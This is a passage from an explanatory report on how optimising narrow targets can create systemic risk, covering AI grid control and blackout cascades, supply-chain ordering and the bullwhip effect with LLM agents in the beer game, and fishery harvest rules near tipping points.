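Growing demand loads power lines more heavily and causes more blackouts. Blackouts lead to upgrades, which reduce the loading again. In one simulation, the average loading settled at about 70% of the lines' capacity.

Dobson and colleagues found that the balance lies near a critical point, where large cascades become much more likely. A simpler model in the same paper makes the change easy to calculate. It has 1,000 parts, each of which fails if its load exceeds 1. Their loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every part. If the average load is L, the loads cover a range of 2(1 − L), so the number of further failures that each failure causes is, on average,

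m = 1,000 × 0.0004 / (2(1 − L)) = 0.2 / (1 − L)

| Average load | m | What happens after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Large cascades are very rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | Cascades of many different sizes occur |
| 0.9 | 2 | All 1,000 parts fail in 80% of cases |

Near the critical point, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, so large blackouts are rarer than small ones but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the probability of each exact size is proportional to size to the power of −1.5, which is within the range that Dobson and colleagues report for North America. If one range of sizes is ten times another, blackouts in the larger range are about a third as frequent but ten times as large, so they do about three times as much damage in total. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) likewise found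 that large blackouts in western North America carried more risk than medium-sized ones. The average size varied greatly from year to year, so a few good years are weak evidence of low risk.

### When fewer small blackouts mean more large ones

Dobson and colleagues used OPA to test what happens when operators get better at handling minor overloads. On a test grid with 118 junctions, they stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small cascades became rarer, as expected, but large cascades became more frequent once the grid had settled into its new balance.

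The likely reason is that preventing small blackouts also prevents the upgrades that would have followed them, while demand keeps growing. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out small forest fires, which lets brush build up, so a fire that escapes control burns a much larger area.

L2RPN agents also resolve minor overloads, so the result could apply to them, but only if demand keeps growing, upgrades depend on blackouts, and the agent is much better at stopping small cascades than large ones. Demand is now growing in areas with many new data centres. The harm takes time to appear because the grid has fewer failures at first.

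Dobson and colleagues claim only that some protective measures have this effect, and their account also suggests a remedy. Engineers already respond to near misses, though less strongly than to blackouts. If a grid operator considered an upgrade whenever an agent resolved an overload, the agent's fixes would not hide the need for one.

### Objections to OPA

OPA omits much of what happens in a real blackout. It assumes uniform voltage, for example, so it cannot represent the overvoltage that spread through Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

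The OPA model of cascading blackouts matches some historical data well, partly because researchers adjusted it to do so. *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with records from western North America. The model matched the records well on simplified maps of the grid with 1,553 and 2,504 junctions. On a detailed map with 19,402 junctions, more than 160 times as many as in the largest common test grid for AI, the comparison failed "fairly badly". The researchers fixed this by dividing the probability that an overloaded line fails by ten in the branching outer parts of the grid. They had a physical reason to lower the probability there, but they chose how much to lower it to fit the data.

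Blackout sizes could follow a power law even if grids do not drift towards a critical point. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found strong statistical support for the power law in records from 1984 to 2006, but accept that other explanations are possible. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer one in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. In their model, a grid breaks into isolated parts, and the number of people without power depends on the size of the cities in each part. City sizes follow a power law, so blackout sizes do too. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) says there is insufficient statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves as OPA assumes. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, found that the results of such models depend heavily on the network's layout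 and the rules for when overloaded lines fail.

Even if OPA matched past blackouts perfectly, that would not test what happens when operators prevent the small ones. Hines and colleagues found that large US blackouts had not become less frequent over the period, even after allowing for growth in demand. OPA would predict this despite engineers' efforts, but many other explanations would also fit. The model gives good reason to monitor how a grid changes after AI control begins, but it is a weak basis for predicting that large blackouts will increase.

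### Average and worst-case performance

A controller can improve the average result while making the worst one worse, whether or not OPA describes real grids accurately. The figures in this table are invented.

| Outage | Lost without AI (MW) | Lost with AI (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | 500 | 50 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With AI, the average loss falls from 500 to 420 MW and four of the five outages almost disappear, but the worst one doubles in size. If harm grows with the square of the power lost, perhaps because neighbouring areas can no longer help, the total harm is about 2.5 times as great with AI as without it.

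An L2RPN score could not reveal this, because the game ends when the first customer loses power. A better test would simulate each cascade to its end and report the average loss in the worst 1% of runs as well as the average across all runs. It would also need many more runs. A disaster that happens once in ten years on average has about a 5% chance of occurring in 24 randomly chosen weeks. The organisers chose their test weeks to cover a range of difficult conditions, but 24 weeks are still too few to measure rare events.

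Long periods of grid operation are easy to simulate, and participants in 2020 could train their agents on hundreds of simulated years. Testing for the effect that Dobson and colleagues found would be harder, because electricity demand would have to grow and owners would have to upgrade lines while the agent was in control.

### Who decides in real control rooms

Grid operators mostly use AI to inform the people who make decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as giving insights and recommendations to its operators in Texas. The GridOptions tool from TenneT, a Dutch and German grid operator, also makes recommendations. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, offers a language-model tool that sorts alarms and answers questions in plain English (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a similar alarm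 tool from a US national laboratory.

Other projects are still at an early stage. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, of California's grid operator, describe a pilot that uses language models to help check requests for planned maintenance. In Britain, NESO's *The Volta programme* describes work with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, to bring AI into dispatch, which means telling power stations how much to produce. PJM (2024) concluded from its own trials that AI had enormous potential but that realising it would take time.

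The Swiss operator, Swissgrid, has given AI more authority. Its Optimizer tool predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Control energy is power that suppliers add or withhold at short notice to keep supply and demand equal. Staff monitor the process, and the task is much narrower than the one in L2RPN because the tool manages only control energy and does not rearrange the lines. Someone still has to make sure that there are enough reserves for the tool to use.

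Simpler automation already has far more power over the grid than AI advice does. Circuit breakers, for example, disconnect faulty lines too quickly for an operator to approve it first, whereas AI advice takes effect only if a person accepts it. Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the advice is a sequence of five switching actions and the operator has minutes to judge it. The operator could first run the sequence through an independent simulator, but simulating only present conditions would not show whether the rearranged grid could survive the next fault. To check that, the operator would also have to simulate the loss of each remaining line.

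## Automated ordering in supply chains

Unlike the programs in the L2RPN competitions, which receive data on a whole grid, companies in a supply chain usually see only their own stock and their customers' orders, and they wait weeks for what they order. Under these conditions, a small change in what consumers buy can become a large swing in orders further up the chain. Procter & Gamble executives named this the bullwhip effect after noticing that consumers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders varied and wholesalers' orders varied even more. Automated ordering can dampen these swings, but some AI agents also cause them.

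### The beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer game, a board game from MIT in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the players ship beer to the stage below and order more from the stage above, while the factory brews its own. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes a customer costs $1. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

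*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989) analysed 11 games in which 44 students and executives ran a simulated beer supply chain. Consumer demand rose from four cases a week to eight in week 5. The factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and the variance of its orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Players ran out of beer, then had far too much when late deliveries arrived. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule, although Sterman had tuned the rule by simulating the same game.

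A narrow metric was not to blame. Each player put $1 into a pot for the team with the lowest total cost, so everyone had a reason to care about the whole chain. The players' main mistake was to neglect beer that they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman described their decisions with the rule

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order)

In this rule, a is the share of a gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the share of the goods already on order that the player takes into account. The average b was only 0.34. Suppose a player is 20 cases short, a is 1 and deliveries take three weeks. If b is 1, the player orders an extra 20 cases once, but if b is 0, the player orders an extra 20 in each of three weeks and ends up with 40 too many. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first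 one arrives.

One factory manager in the experiment took full account of goods on order, and that factory's orders rose by only 85% as much as the orders it received. One manager who does this can therefore dampen the swings. Consistency alone helps much less, since costs fell by only about 5% when Sterman replaced the players with rules fitted to their own decisions.

Most players blamed the consumers, guessing that demand had risen and then collapsed. Knowing more about demand does not cure the problem, however. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the problem persisted even when all the players knew the probability of each level of demand.

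### Why a sensible rule amplifies

The bullwhip effect also occurs when nobody makes the mistake that Sterman's players made. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) studied a retailer who forecasts demand and orders enough to meet it in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. Their chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* sets out the calculation.

The retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods, and aims to have L periods' worth of forecast demand in stock or on order. L is the lead time, which is 1 if an order placed at the end of one period arrives at the start of the next. Each order replaces what the retailer has just sold and adjusts for any change in the target. When the average moves forward by one period, it gains the newest demand and drops the oldest, so

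order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × demand that drops out

If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variances of the two terms add up. The variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is then

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, this ratio is 2.12. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 cases a week but sells 110 in one week. It then orders 114 cases, 110 to replace its sales and 4 because its forecast for each of two weeks has risen by 2. Five weeks later, when the good week drops out of the average, the shop orders 96.

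The supplier sees these exaggerated orders and applies the same rule to them. If every stage can see consumer demand, each can forecast from that instead, but the lead times still add up along the chain. The table gives the variance of each stage's orders as a multiple of the variance of consumer demand, with L = 2 at every stage and p = 5.

| Stage | Each sees only its customer's orders | All see consumer demand |
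|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Sharing information therefore removes about half of the variance at the factory. The figures in the right-hand column are exact if firms hold no extra safety stock that varies with their forecast errors, and those in the middle column are minimums from the second stage upwards. The calculation assumes that firms can return surplus stock free of charge, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference.

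Averaging over 20 periods instead of 5 reduces the ratio to 1.22 per stage, or about 2.2 over four stages. But the forecast then takes 20 periods to fully reflect a real change in demand. A retailer who never changed the target would cause no bullwhip effect, but would have to guess what it should be.

A spreadsheet can apply this rule, so automation could produce the bullwhip effect long before AI. The amplification also stops growing at the end of the chain, a limit that a financial run may not have.

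### Inflated orders in a shortage

A shortage adds positive feedback. Chen and colleagues describe how retailers who expect a supplier to ration goods by order size order more than they need. Suppose two shops need 60 cases each and the supplier has only 100. If both order 60, each receives 50. If one orders 120, it receives about 67 and the other only 33. Both therefore have a reason to order 120. If they both do, each still receives 50, but the supplier sees orders for 240 cases instead of 120 and may expand production beyond what the shops need.

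In this case, a narrow metric does cause the problem, because each shop protects its own supply at the other's expense. An AI agent that minimised one shop's costs would have the same incentive to inflate its orders. The supplier could remove that incentive by rationing by past sales rather than by orders.

### A reinforcement learning player

In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) used Q-learning to train a neural network to play one of the game's four roles. The network receives only local information but is trained to minimise the cost of the whole chain. Training takes a lot of computing, but a firm can do it in advance, and starting from a network trained for a similar game makes it about ten times faster.

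The researchers report that their player came close to the best possible orders when its teammates followed a standard rule that restores stock to a fixed target. When the teammates ordered more like people, it did much better than a player following that rule. This suggests that a learning agent can compensate for other firms' poor ordering, as the careful factory manager did in Sterman's experiment. The result does not show what happens when all four stages use learning agents that adapt to one another.

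### Language models in all four roles

In late 2025, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that LLM agents playing the beer game "overcame the bullwhip effect".

Their follow-up, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), reports less favourable results. Each of the four agents received figures for its stock, unfilled orders, latest incoming order and costs, and replied with the number of cases to order.

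The table shows average total costs over 20 weeks. In some versions, a coordinating agent told every stage what consumers were buying. Others capped each agent's total spending.

| Model | No help | Consumer demand shared | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
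| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The paper's headline result is that AI agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with the student teams' average of 3,207, but a few very bad games raised that average. The median team's cost was 1,735, and GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 without help did worse than the median. The best student team, at about 696, beat Qwen without help and came close to Qwen's best result. The paper is inconsistent about which small Qwen model produced the Qwen figures. A comparison with an ordinary ordering rule would be more useful to a firm, since Sterman's rule produced only a tenth of his human teams' costs.

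Giving the models more information did not always help. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Information about goods on order, which Sterman's players neglected, helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

The wording of the objective also affected costs. Asking models to minimise the weighted average of storage and backlog costs, instead of the total cost, reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The researchers call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their results costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, and fell by 15% for Llama 4.

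### Different results from identical games

The researchers also ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping the demand and the prompts the same. The spread in the table is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Agents | Average cost | Spread | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
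| Qwen with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Orders varied little between runs at the retailer but widely at the factory, and the differences grew over time. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when consumers bought four cases every week, so the AI agents themselves created the disturbance. A fixed rule would have kept ordering four cases.

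A simplified model in the paper explains how small inconsistencies grow. An agent that sets its target one case too high orders one case too many, then one too few the next week to correct it. If each agent's target has an independent random error with variance s², the variance of the factory's orders is at least

2s² × (1 + G + G² + G³)

where G is the amplification at each stage. This is the same series as for a chain of failures, cut off after four terms. If agents aim to cover two weeks of demand and give the latest order a weight of one-third in their forecasts, G is about 2.9. An error with a standard deviation of one case then produces a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases in the retailer's orders and 8.4 in the factory's.

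Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not solve the problem. The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, which matches Sterman's finding that consistency alone saved people little.

People were hardly more reliable. Six student teams that played for 25 weeks had costs between 1,583 and 14,755, and the researchers excluded a seventh team whose costs were almost 80,000. Some of this spread reflects differences between the students, whereas every AI run used the same model. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that teams of identical LLM agents produced a clear bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's. Sharing information reduced the effect for most groups of agents.

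### Shared experience and shared rewards

Joint training gave the best results in the 25-week game. It used reinforcement learning on groups of simulated games to encourage orders that led to lower costs than the group's average. One model learned from all four roles, and a separate copy then filled each role using only local information. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with untrained agents.

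The experiment changed two things at once, so it does not prove that agents need a shared objective. The separately trained models had neither a common reward nor experience of the other roles. Of the several rewards tried for the jointly trained model, the most successful scored each order by the later costs of the stage that placed it, not by the cost of the whole chain. Shared experience may therefore have mattered more than a shared reward. A stage's own costs also give a clearer signal about a particular order than a total that depends on three other stages.

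Competing or independent firms would find joint training difficult, because it requires cost data from the whole chain. A spending limit needs much less cooperation.

### Large disruptions

None of these LLM results shows that the savings would survive a large disruption. The jointly trained model learned from games with random demand around a steady average and was tested on the usual rise in demand from four cases to eight. That pattern was new to the model, but the change was small, and the test included no factory closure, blocked port or supplier rationing.

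The spending limit could make a disruption worse. The researchers set it at twice total consumer demand, which they knew in advance. In the 25-week game, consumers want 184 cases, so the limit would allow about 368 if one case counts as one unit of spending. If demand rose to 20 cases a week instead of eight, consumers would want 436 cases, more than the limit would let the retailer order. The researchers acknowledge that too strict a limit can prevent a proper response to a real shock. A limit on sudden increases, which a manager could lift after checking the cause, would be safer than a fixed total.

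Real industries show the basic pattern. Sterman found that US production from 1947 to 1987 fluctuated more for materials than for consumer goods, and that the swings reached materials later. He doubts that managers forget their own orders, as the players in his experiment seemed to. A more likely problem is that firms cannot see how much their competitors have already ordered. An AI agent with perfect records of its own firm's orders would still lack that information.

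These figures cover whole industries and predate AI agents, so they cannot show whether AI would improve ordering. A firm can test this by comparing the variance of its orders with the variance of its sales, before and after an agent takes over ordering. To learn how the agent would respond to a disruption, the firm would also have to simulate one in which suppliers run out of stock and customers inflate their orders.

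## Fisheries, farms and lakes managed for a single target

A fish stock can regrow only from the fish that are left, so it is both the source of the catch and the buffer against a bad year. Long before AI, ecologists worked out what happens when managers count only the catch, and their theory also applies to lakes and farmland. There is much less evidence about what AI adds, and most of it comes from simulations, whose results are fairly encouraging, and from the judgement of experts, who are mostly worried.

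### The largest sustainable catch

Suppose that a stock of B tonnes of fish grows each year by

r × B × (1 − B/K)

Here K is the largest stock the water can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. With r = 0.4 per year and K = 1,000 tonnes, a stock of 100 tonnes grows by only 36 tonnes a year because it has few parents, and a stock of 900 tonnes grows by the same amount because food is short. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. This peak, rK/4, is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock can replace every year.

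A manager who wants as many fish as possible sets a yearly quota of 100 tonnes. Then a bad year cuts the stock to 450 tonnes. The stock now grows by only 99 tonnes a year, so the boats take one tonne more than it replaces, and the shortfall widens as the stock shrinks. The stock is 438 tonnes after 10 years, 380 after 30 and 282 after 40. In the 48th year, too few fish remain to fill the quota. The catch meets its target every year until then, so anyone watching only the catch gets no warning.

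With a quota of 80 tonnes, growth at a stock of 450 tonnes exceeds the catch by 19 tonnes and the stock recovers. Growth equals the catch at two stock levels, 724 and 276 tonnes. The stock settles at 724 and returns there after a shock, as long as more than 276 tonnes survive. The lower level is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state by itself, in this case one with no fish.

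| Quota | Stock settles at | Tipping point | Buffer between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 95 | 612 | 388 | 224 |
| 90 | 658 | 342 | 316 |
| 80 | 724 | 276 | 447 |
| 50 | 854 | 146 | 707 |

The buffer equals K × √(1 − quota/100). Because of the square root, the first small cut in the catch adds the most to the buffer. Giving up 1% of the catch creates a buffer of 100 tonnes, and a program that finds that last 1% uses up the same 100 tonnes. The cautious forester in Newman and colleagues' model similarly gave up a little yield for a large gain in safety.

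The danger comes as much from the fixed quota as from the target. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie et al., 2023) describes two common rules that respond to the size of the stock. A constant mortality rule takes the same share of the stock every year. A share of 20% yields 100 tonnes from a stock of 500 but only 90 from a stock of 450, so the smaller stock recovers. A constant escapement rule leaves a set number of fish in the water and closes the fishery whenever the stock is below that number. Both rules can reach the maximum yield without the danger of the fixed quota, but only if the manager's figures are right. If r is really 0.2, taking 20% a year eventually removes nearly the whole stock.

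### The pathology of steady output

Managers often want a steady supply as well as a large one. *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) argues that wanting a steady supply is dangerous in itself. The "pathology" in the title is a loss of resilience that occurs when managers reduce the range of an ecosystem's natural variation. *Adaptive Management a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) defines resilience as a system's ability to go through a disturbance, change and reorganise, and still keep the same basic structure and ways of functioning.

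Holling and Meffe argue that success makes the problem worse. Once an agency has a resource under control, it cuts back on research and monitoring and concentrates on making control more efficient. Industries come to depend on the steady supply and demand more of the same. Meanwhile the ecosystem changes, with few people still monitoring it. Holling and Meffe blame the mistaken assumption that the problem is clearly defined, fairly simple and mostly linear, so that doubling the cause doubles the effect. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

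The Goulburn-Broken catchment in south-eastern Australia is a historical example. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, describe how farming there came to concentrate on high-value cash crops. The region adapted well to the swings in price and weather that affected these crops, but the standardised way of growing them made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a critical threshold. Crop income did not reflect the salt while it was building up, and groundwater flows across farm boundaries. The region had become robust to familiar shocks but fragile to an unfamiliar one, a pattern Carlson and Doyle call highly optimised tolerance.

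People made this mistake without AI. Examples of failure also cannot show how often tight control goes wrong, because reservoirs and pastures that managers have controlled successfully for a century attract less study.

### Why smoothing can shrink the safe range

Carpenter and colleagues tested part of the argument with three mathematical models of ecosystems that have tipping points. In each model, a manager tries to reduce variation over the next few years by making adjustments based on a weighted average of past years.

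| Ecosystem | What the manager smooths | What happens beyond the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Phosphorus from a source such as a sewage plant | Clear water turns cloudy with algae |
| Fishery | Environmental shocks or, in a second version, the catch | The stock collapses |
| Dry rangeland | Grass, by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants | Woody plants replace the grass |

The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters each year and becomes permanently cloudy above 1.84 grams. Smoothing the phosphorus made water quality steadier over periods shorter than about six years, but more variable over longer ones. The lake then turned cloudy at a lower level of pollution. Smoothing shrank the safe range in the other two models as well, with the fish stock collapsing at a lower rate of harvest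 and the grass at a lower density of cattle.

Weather that changes less from one year to the next can be more dangerous, because good and bad years then come in long runs, and a stock that can survive one bad year may not survive six in a row. Suppose the weather changes a stock each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the years are independent, the difference between one year and the next has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the ten-year total has a standard deviation of 3.2. If each year instead resembles the one before, with a correlation of 0.8, and single years vary as much as before, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.6, but that of the ten-year total rises to 7.4.

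Smoothing out an ecosystem's variation also removes a warning, because ecosystems usually become more variable as they approach a tipping point. Similarly, in Dobson and colleagues' model of power grids, preventing small blackouts hid the need for upgrades.

Carpenter and colleagues call their models "a limited family" and note that managers often cannot smooth environmental shocks at all. In the more realistic version of the fishery model, where the manager smooths the catch, the average catch also rose slightly, so smoothing alone may not explain the earlier collapse. In simple linear systems, it is an exact law that reducing variation at some timescales increases it at others, but there is no equally complete theory for ecosystems. The simulated managers also keep smoothing in the same way however close the tipping point is, although a competent person or program could adjust. In an article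 from the Nelson Institute at the University of Wisconsin, Carpenter put the lesson more strongly: "When we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse." The three models support this as a warning, but not as a general rule.

A tipping point may also come from something the manager does not measure. In the theoretical model of *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, the working of an ecosystem depends on its biodiversity. This link created tipping points and left fewer sustainable combinations of harvesting and productivity. A program that optimised harvests using the simpler version of the model, without this link, would therefore overestimate how much it could safely take.

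### How AI could make the problem worse

Two reviews list ways AI could contribute to such failures. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, combined a literature survey with their own data, including a list of 339 companies that develop sensors, robots or AI for farming, forestry and fish farming. They call many of the risks tentative and hard to quantify.

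Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) published a newer review, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, through the German Informatics Society. They reviewed literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six people, two each on agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They treat the interviews as illustrations, not primary evidence. They call the review an "expert assessment", but they did not poll experts or measure how far experts agree.

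Uniform farming advice is one of the main concerns. If thousands of farms follow similar recommendations, they may plant the same crops and suffer from the same pest or drought, a common-mode failure caused by algorithmic monoculture. Galaz and colleagues give an economic reason to expect such monoculture. Automation seems to benefit large farms most, because they can spread its fixed costs over more land, and this encourages larger and simpler agricultural landscapes. An expert on food security told Schön and colleagues that AI models may overlook small farmers who grow indigenous crops, and that varied crops and techniques make a farm more resilient.

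However, uniform models may be hard to build. An expert on waste-sorting robots said that a model trained at one plant had failed at another nearby. A second expert said that a company had given up on a universal model for all kinds of waste. Soil and weather may well vary as much as waste does. If so, suppliers will have to either adapt their models to each region, which would preserve some variety, or sell farmers advice that does not fit local conditions. Galaz and colleagues cite a dispute that arose after a forest carbon model developed in Australia was used in Indonesia.

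AI could also make extraction easier. Schön and colleagues describe oil and gas companies using it to find and produce more, and argue that it could make new sites profitable. In a fishery, high costs can protect the stock by making it unprofitable to fish when fish are scarce. Suppose the boats in the earlier example, with a quota of 80, break even when the stock is 400. They stop fishing before the stock falls to the tipping point of 276. If a program that predicts where fish gather doubles the catch from each day at sea, the boats break even at 200 and can profitably fish the stock past the tipping point. This follows from standard fisheries economics, but neither review presents a case in which AI had this effect.

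Lower farming costs can similarly lead farmers to clear more land. Suppose a crop sells for $1,000 a hectare and costs $900 to grow on good land and $1,050 on poor land. If AI cuts costs by 10%, growing it on the poor land costs $945, so clearing that land becomes profitable. Each hectare uses fewer resources, but the farm as a whole may use more. The food security expert feared that AI could strengthen this effect, known as the Jevons paradox. But if many farms expand, the price of the crop should fall, which would limit how much land they clear.

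Galaz and colleagues describe how a fault or cyberattack could spread through a regional food supply chain when farms depend on remote sensors and cloud computing. Stored food would limit the damage from a brief failure, but farms could lose a whole season's harvest if a failure disrupted planting.

### What the reviews document

The reviews document some effects of AI and related technology, but none of them is the collapse of an ecosystem.

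| Concern | Documented or reported | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Poor farming advice | Many farmers use precision tools to put more nitrogen on the least productive parts of their fields | Faulty AI advice could damage harvests and ecosystems |
| Models used in the wrong place | Dispute over a forest model in Indonesia, failure of a waste-sorting model at a second plant | Models built for large farms could harm small ones |
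| Uniform landscapes | Industrial farming has reduced biodiversity | AI could speed up the loss |
| Easier extraction | Oil and gas companies use AI to raise production | AI could open new sites and damage more ecosystems |
| Cascades in food supply | Farms increasingly depend on connected equipment | A local fault or attack could spread through the supply chain |

The nitrogen example is the most useful for judging AI's effect on ecosystems. Precision tools are meant to reduce fertiliser use, but Galaz and colleagues report that many farmers use them to apply more where yields are low, in the hope of raising those yields. Optimising for yield in this way can harm the water downstream, because nitrogen that crops do not absorb can wash into rivers and lakes and feed algae. However, the tools do not necessarily use AI, and the reviews do not measure what happened to the water.

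Schön and colleagues, who searched the literature in the summer of 2025, write that the evidence for large-scale disruption of ecosystems "remains unquantified". The case that AI amplifies ecological risk therefore rests on plausible mechanisms and the record of earlier technology. That record gives good reason for concern about any tool that increases yields cheaply, but it does not separate the effect of AI from that of other improvements, such as better tractors.

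### Harvest rules that learn

Ecologists have also tried to use AI to manage ecosystems better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) argue that reinforcement learning suits conservation because it deals with changing, uncertain environments and does not need huge amounts of data, since an agent can practise in simulations scientists already have.

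In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested this idea on four simulated ecosystems, the first of which has a well-known tipping point. A fixed population of predators eats the fish but can eat only so many, so a large stock outgrows the losses while a small one stays small. A threshold separates the two, and random shocks can push the stock across it. The agent's reward combined the long-term catch with a penalty if a stock fell close to extinction. The agent received no equations and learned only from the results of its decisions.

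| Simulated ecosystem | Result |
|---|---|
| One species, with a tipping point | The agent learned the best escapement rule, and constant mortality did considerably worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All the rules did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The agent did best, and constant mortality beat constant escapement |
| The same, with one species' growth rate slowly changing | The agent kept its lead |

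Near the tipping point, the agent only matched the best fixed rule. It did better than the fixed rules in the more complicated ecosystems, where it adjusted the number of fish it left in the water according to the stocks of other species. In the last ecosystem, the constant mortality rule with the highest reward often ended in a crash, and safer versions of the rule caught fewer fish, a trade-off the agent largely avoided. Constant escapement, the ideal rule for a single species, lost much of its advantage once other species mattered, so a human expert with too simple a model can also optimise the wrong thing.

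These results are the best evidence that AI could make a harvested ecosystem safer, but the test was easier than managing a real fishery. The agent knew the exact size of every stock, and the boats caught exactly what it ordered. The researchers also trained and tested it in the same kind of simulated ecosystem. When they varied the models' parameters at random, the agent still beat constant escapement. But an agent cannot learn to avoid a tipping point that its simulation omits, and it can hardly learn by trial and error in a real fishery, because some of its errors would cause collapses.

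### Walleye in Alberta

A later study, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024), dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. It simulated walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta's lakes. Each year had a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. The agents received estimates with a typical error of 10%. One received only the estimated stock, and another also received the average weight of the fish.

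The researchers compared the agents with three simpler rules. The table gives average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each, for three objectives. The units differ between columns.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Constant share of the stock | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default rule with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
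| Agent that sees the stock | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Agent that sees the stock and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch and steady catch, the agents did no better than a simple rule with well-chosen settings. Such a rule fits on one line, while a neural network with thousands of parameters is hard to check. The agent that was given the fish's weight did about 30% better than the other rules, but only when the goal counted just large fish. It learned to stop fishing after an exceptional generation, wait until those fish were roughly 10 to 15 years old, and then take up to about three-quarters of the stock in a short burst.

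The steady-catch objective is a useful comparison with the managers in Carpenter and colleagues' models. It gave less weight to each extra tonne in a good year but set no fixed amount to catch. The best harvest rules under this objective took a nearly constant share of the stock, about 12–13% a year, so catches still rose and fell with the number of fish. An objective can therefore favour steadiness without requiring the same yield from an ecosystem every year. The walleye model does not test whether such an objective prevents collapse, because it has no tipping point like the one in the 2023 study.

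### How much the future counts

A designer also has to decide how much an agent values later catches. In reinforcement learning this is often a single number, the discount factor. At 0.9, a tonne of fish next year is worth 0.9 tonnes today.

The mathematician Colin Clark showed in the 1970s that this choice can decide whether a stock survives. In the earlier fishery, if fishing costs nothing and the price never changes, the best stock to leave in the water is

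K/2 × (1 − d/r)

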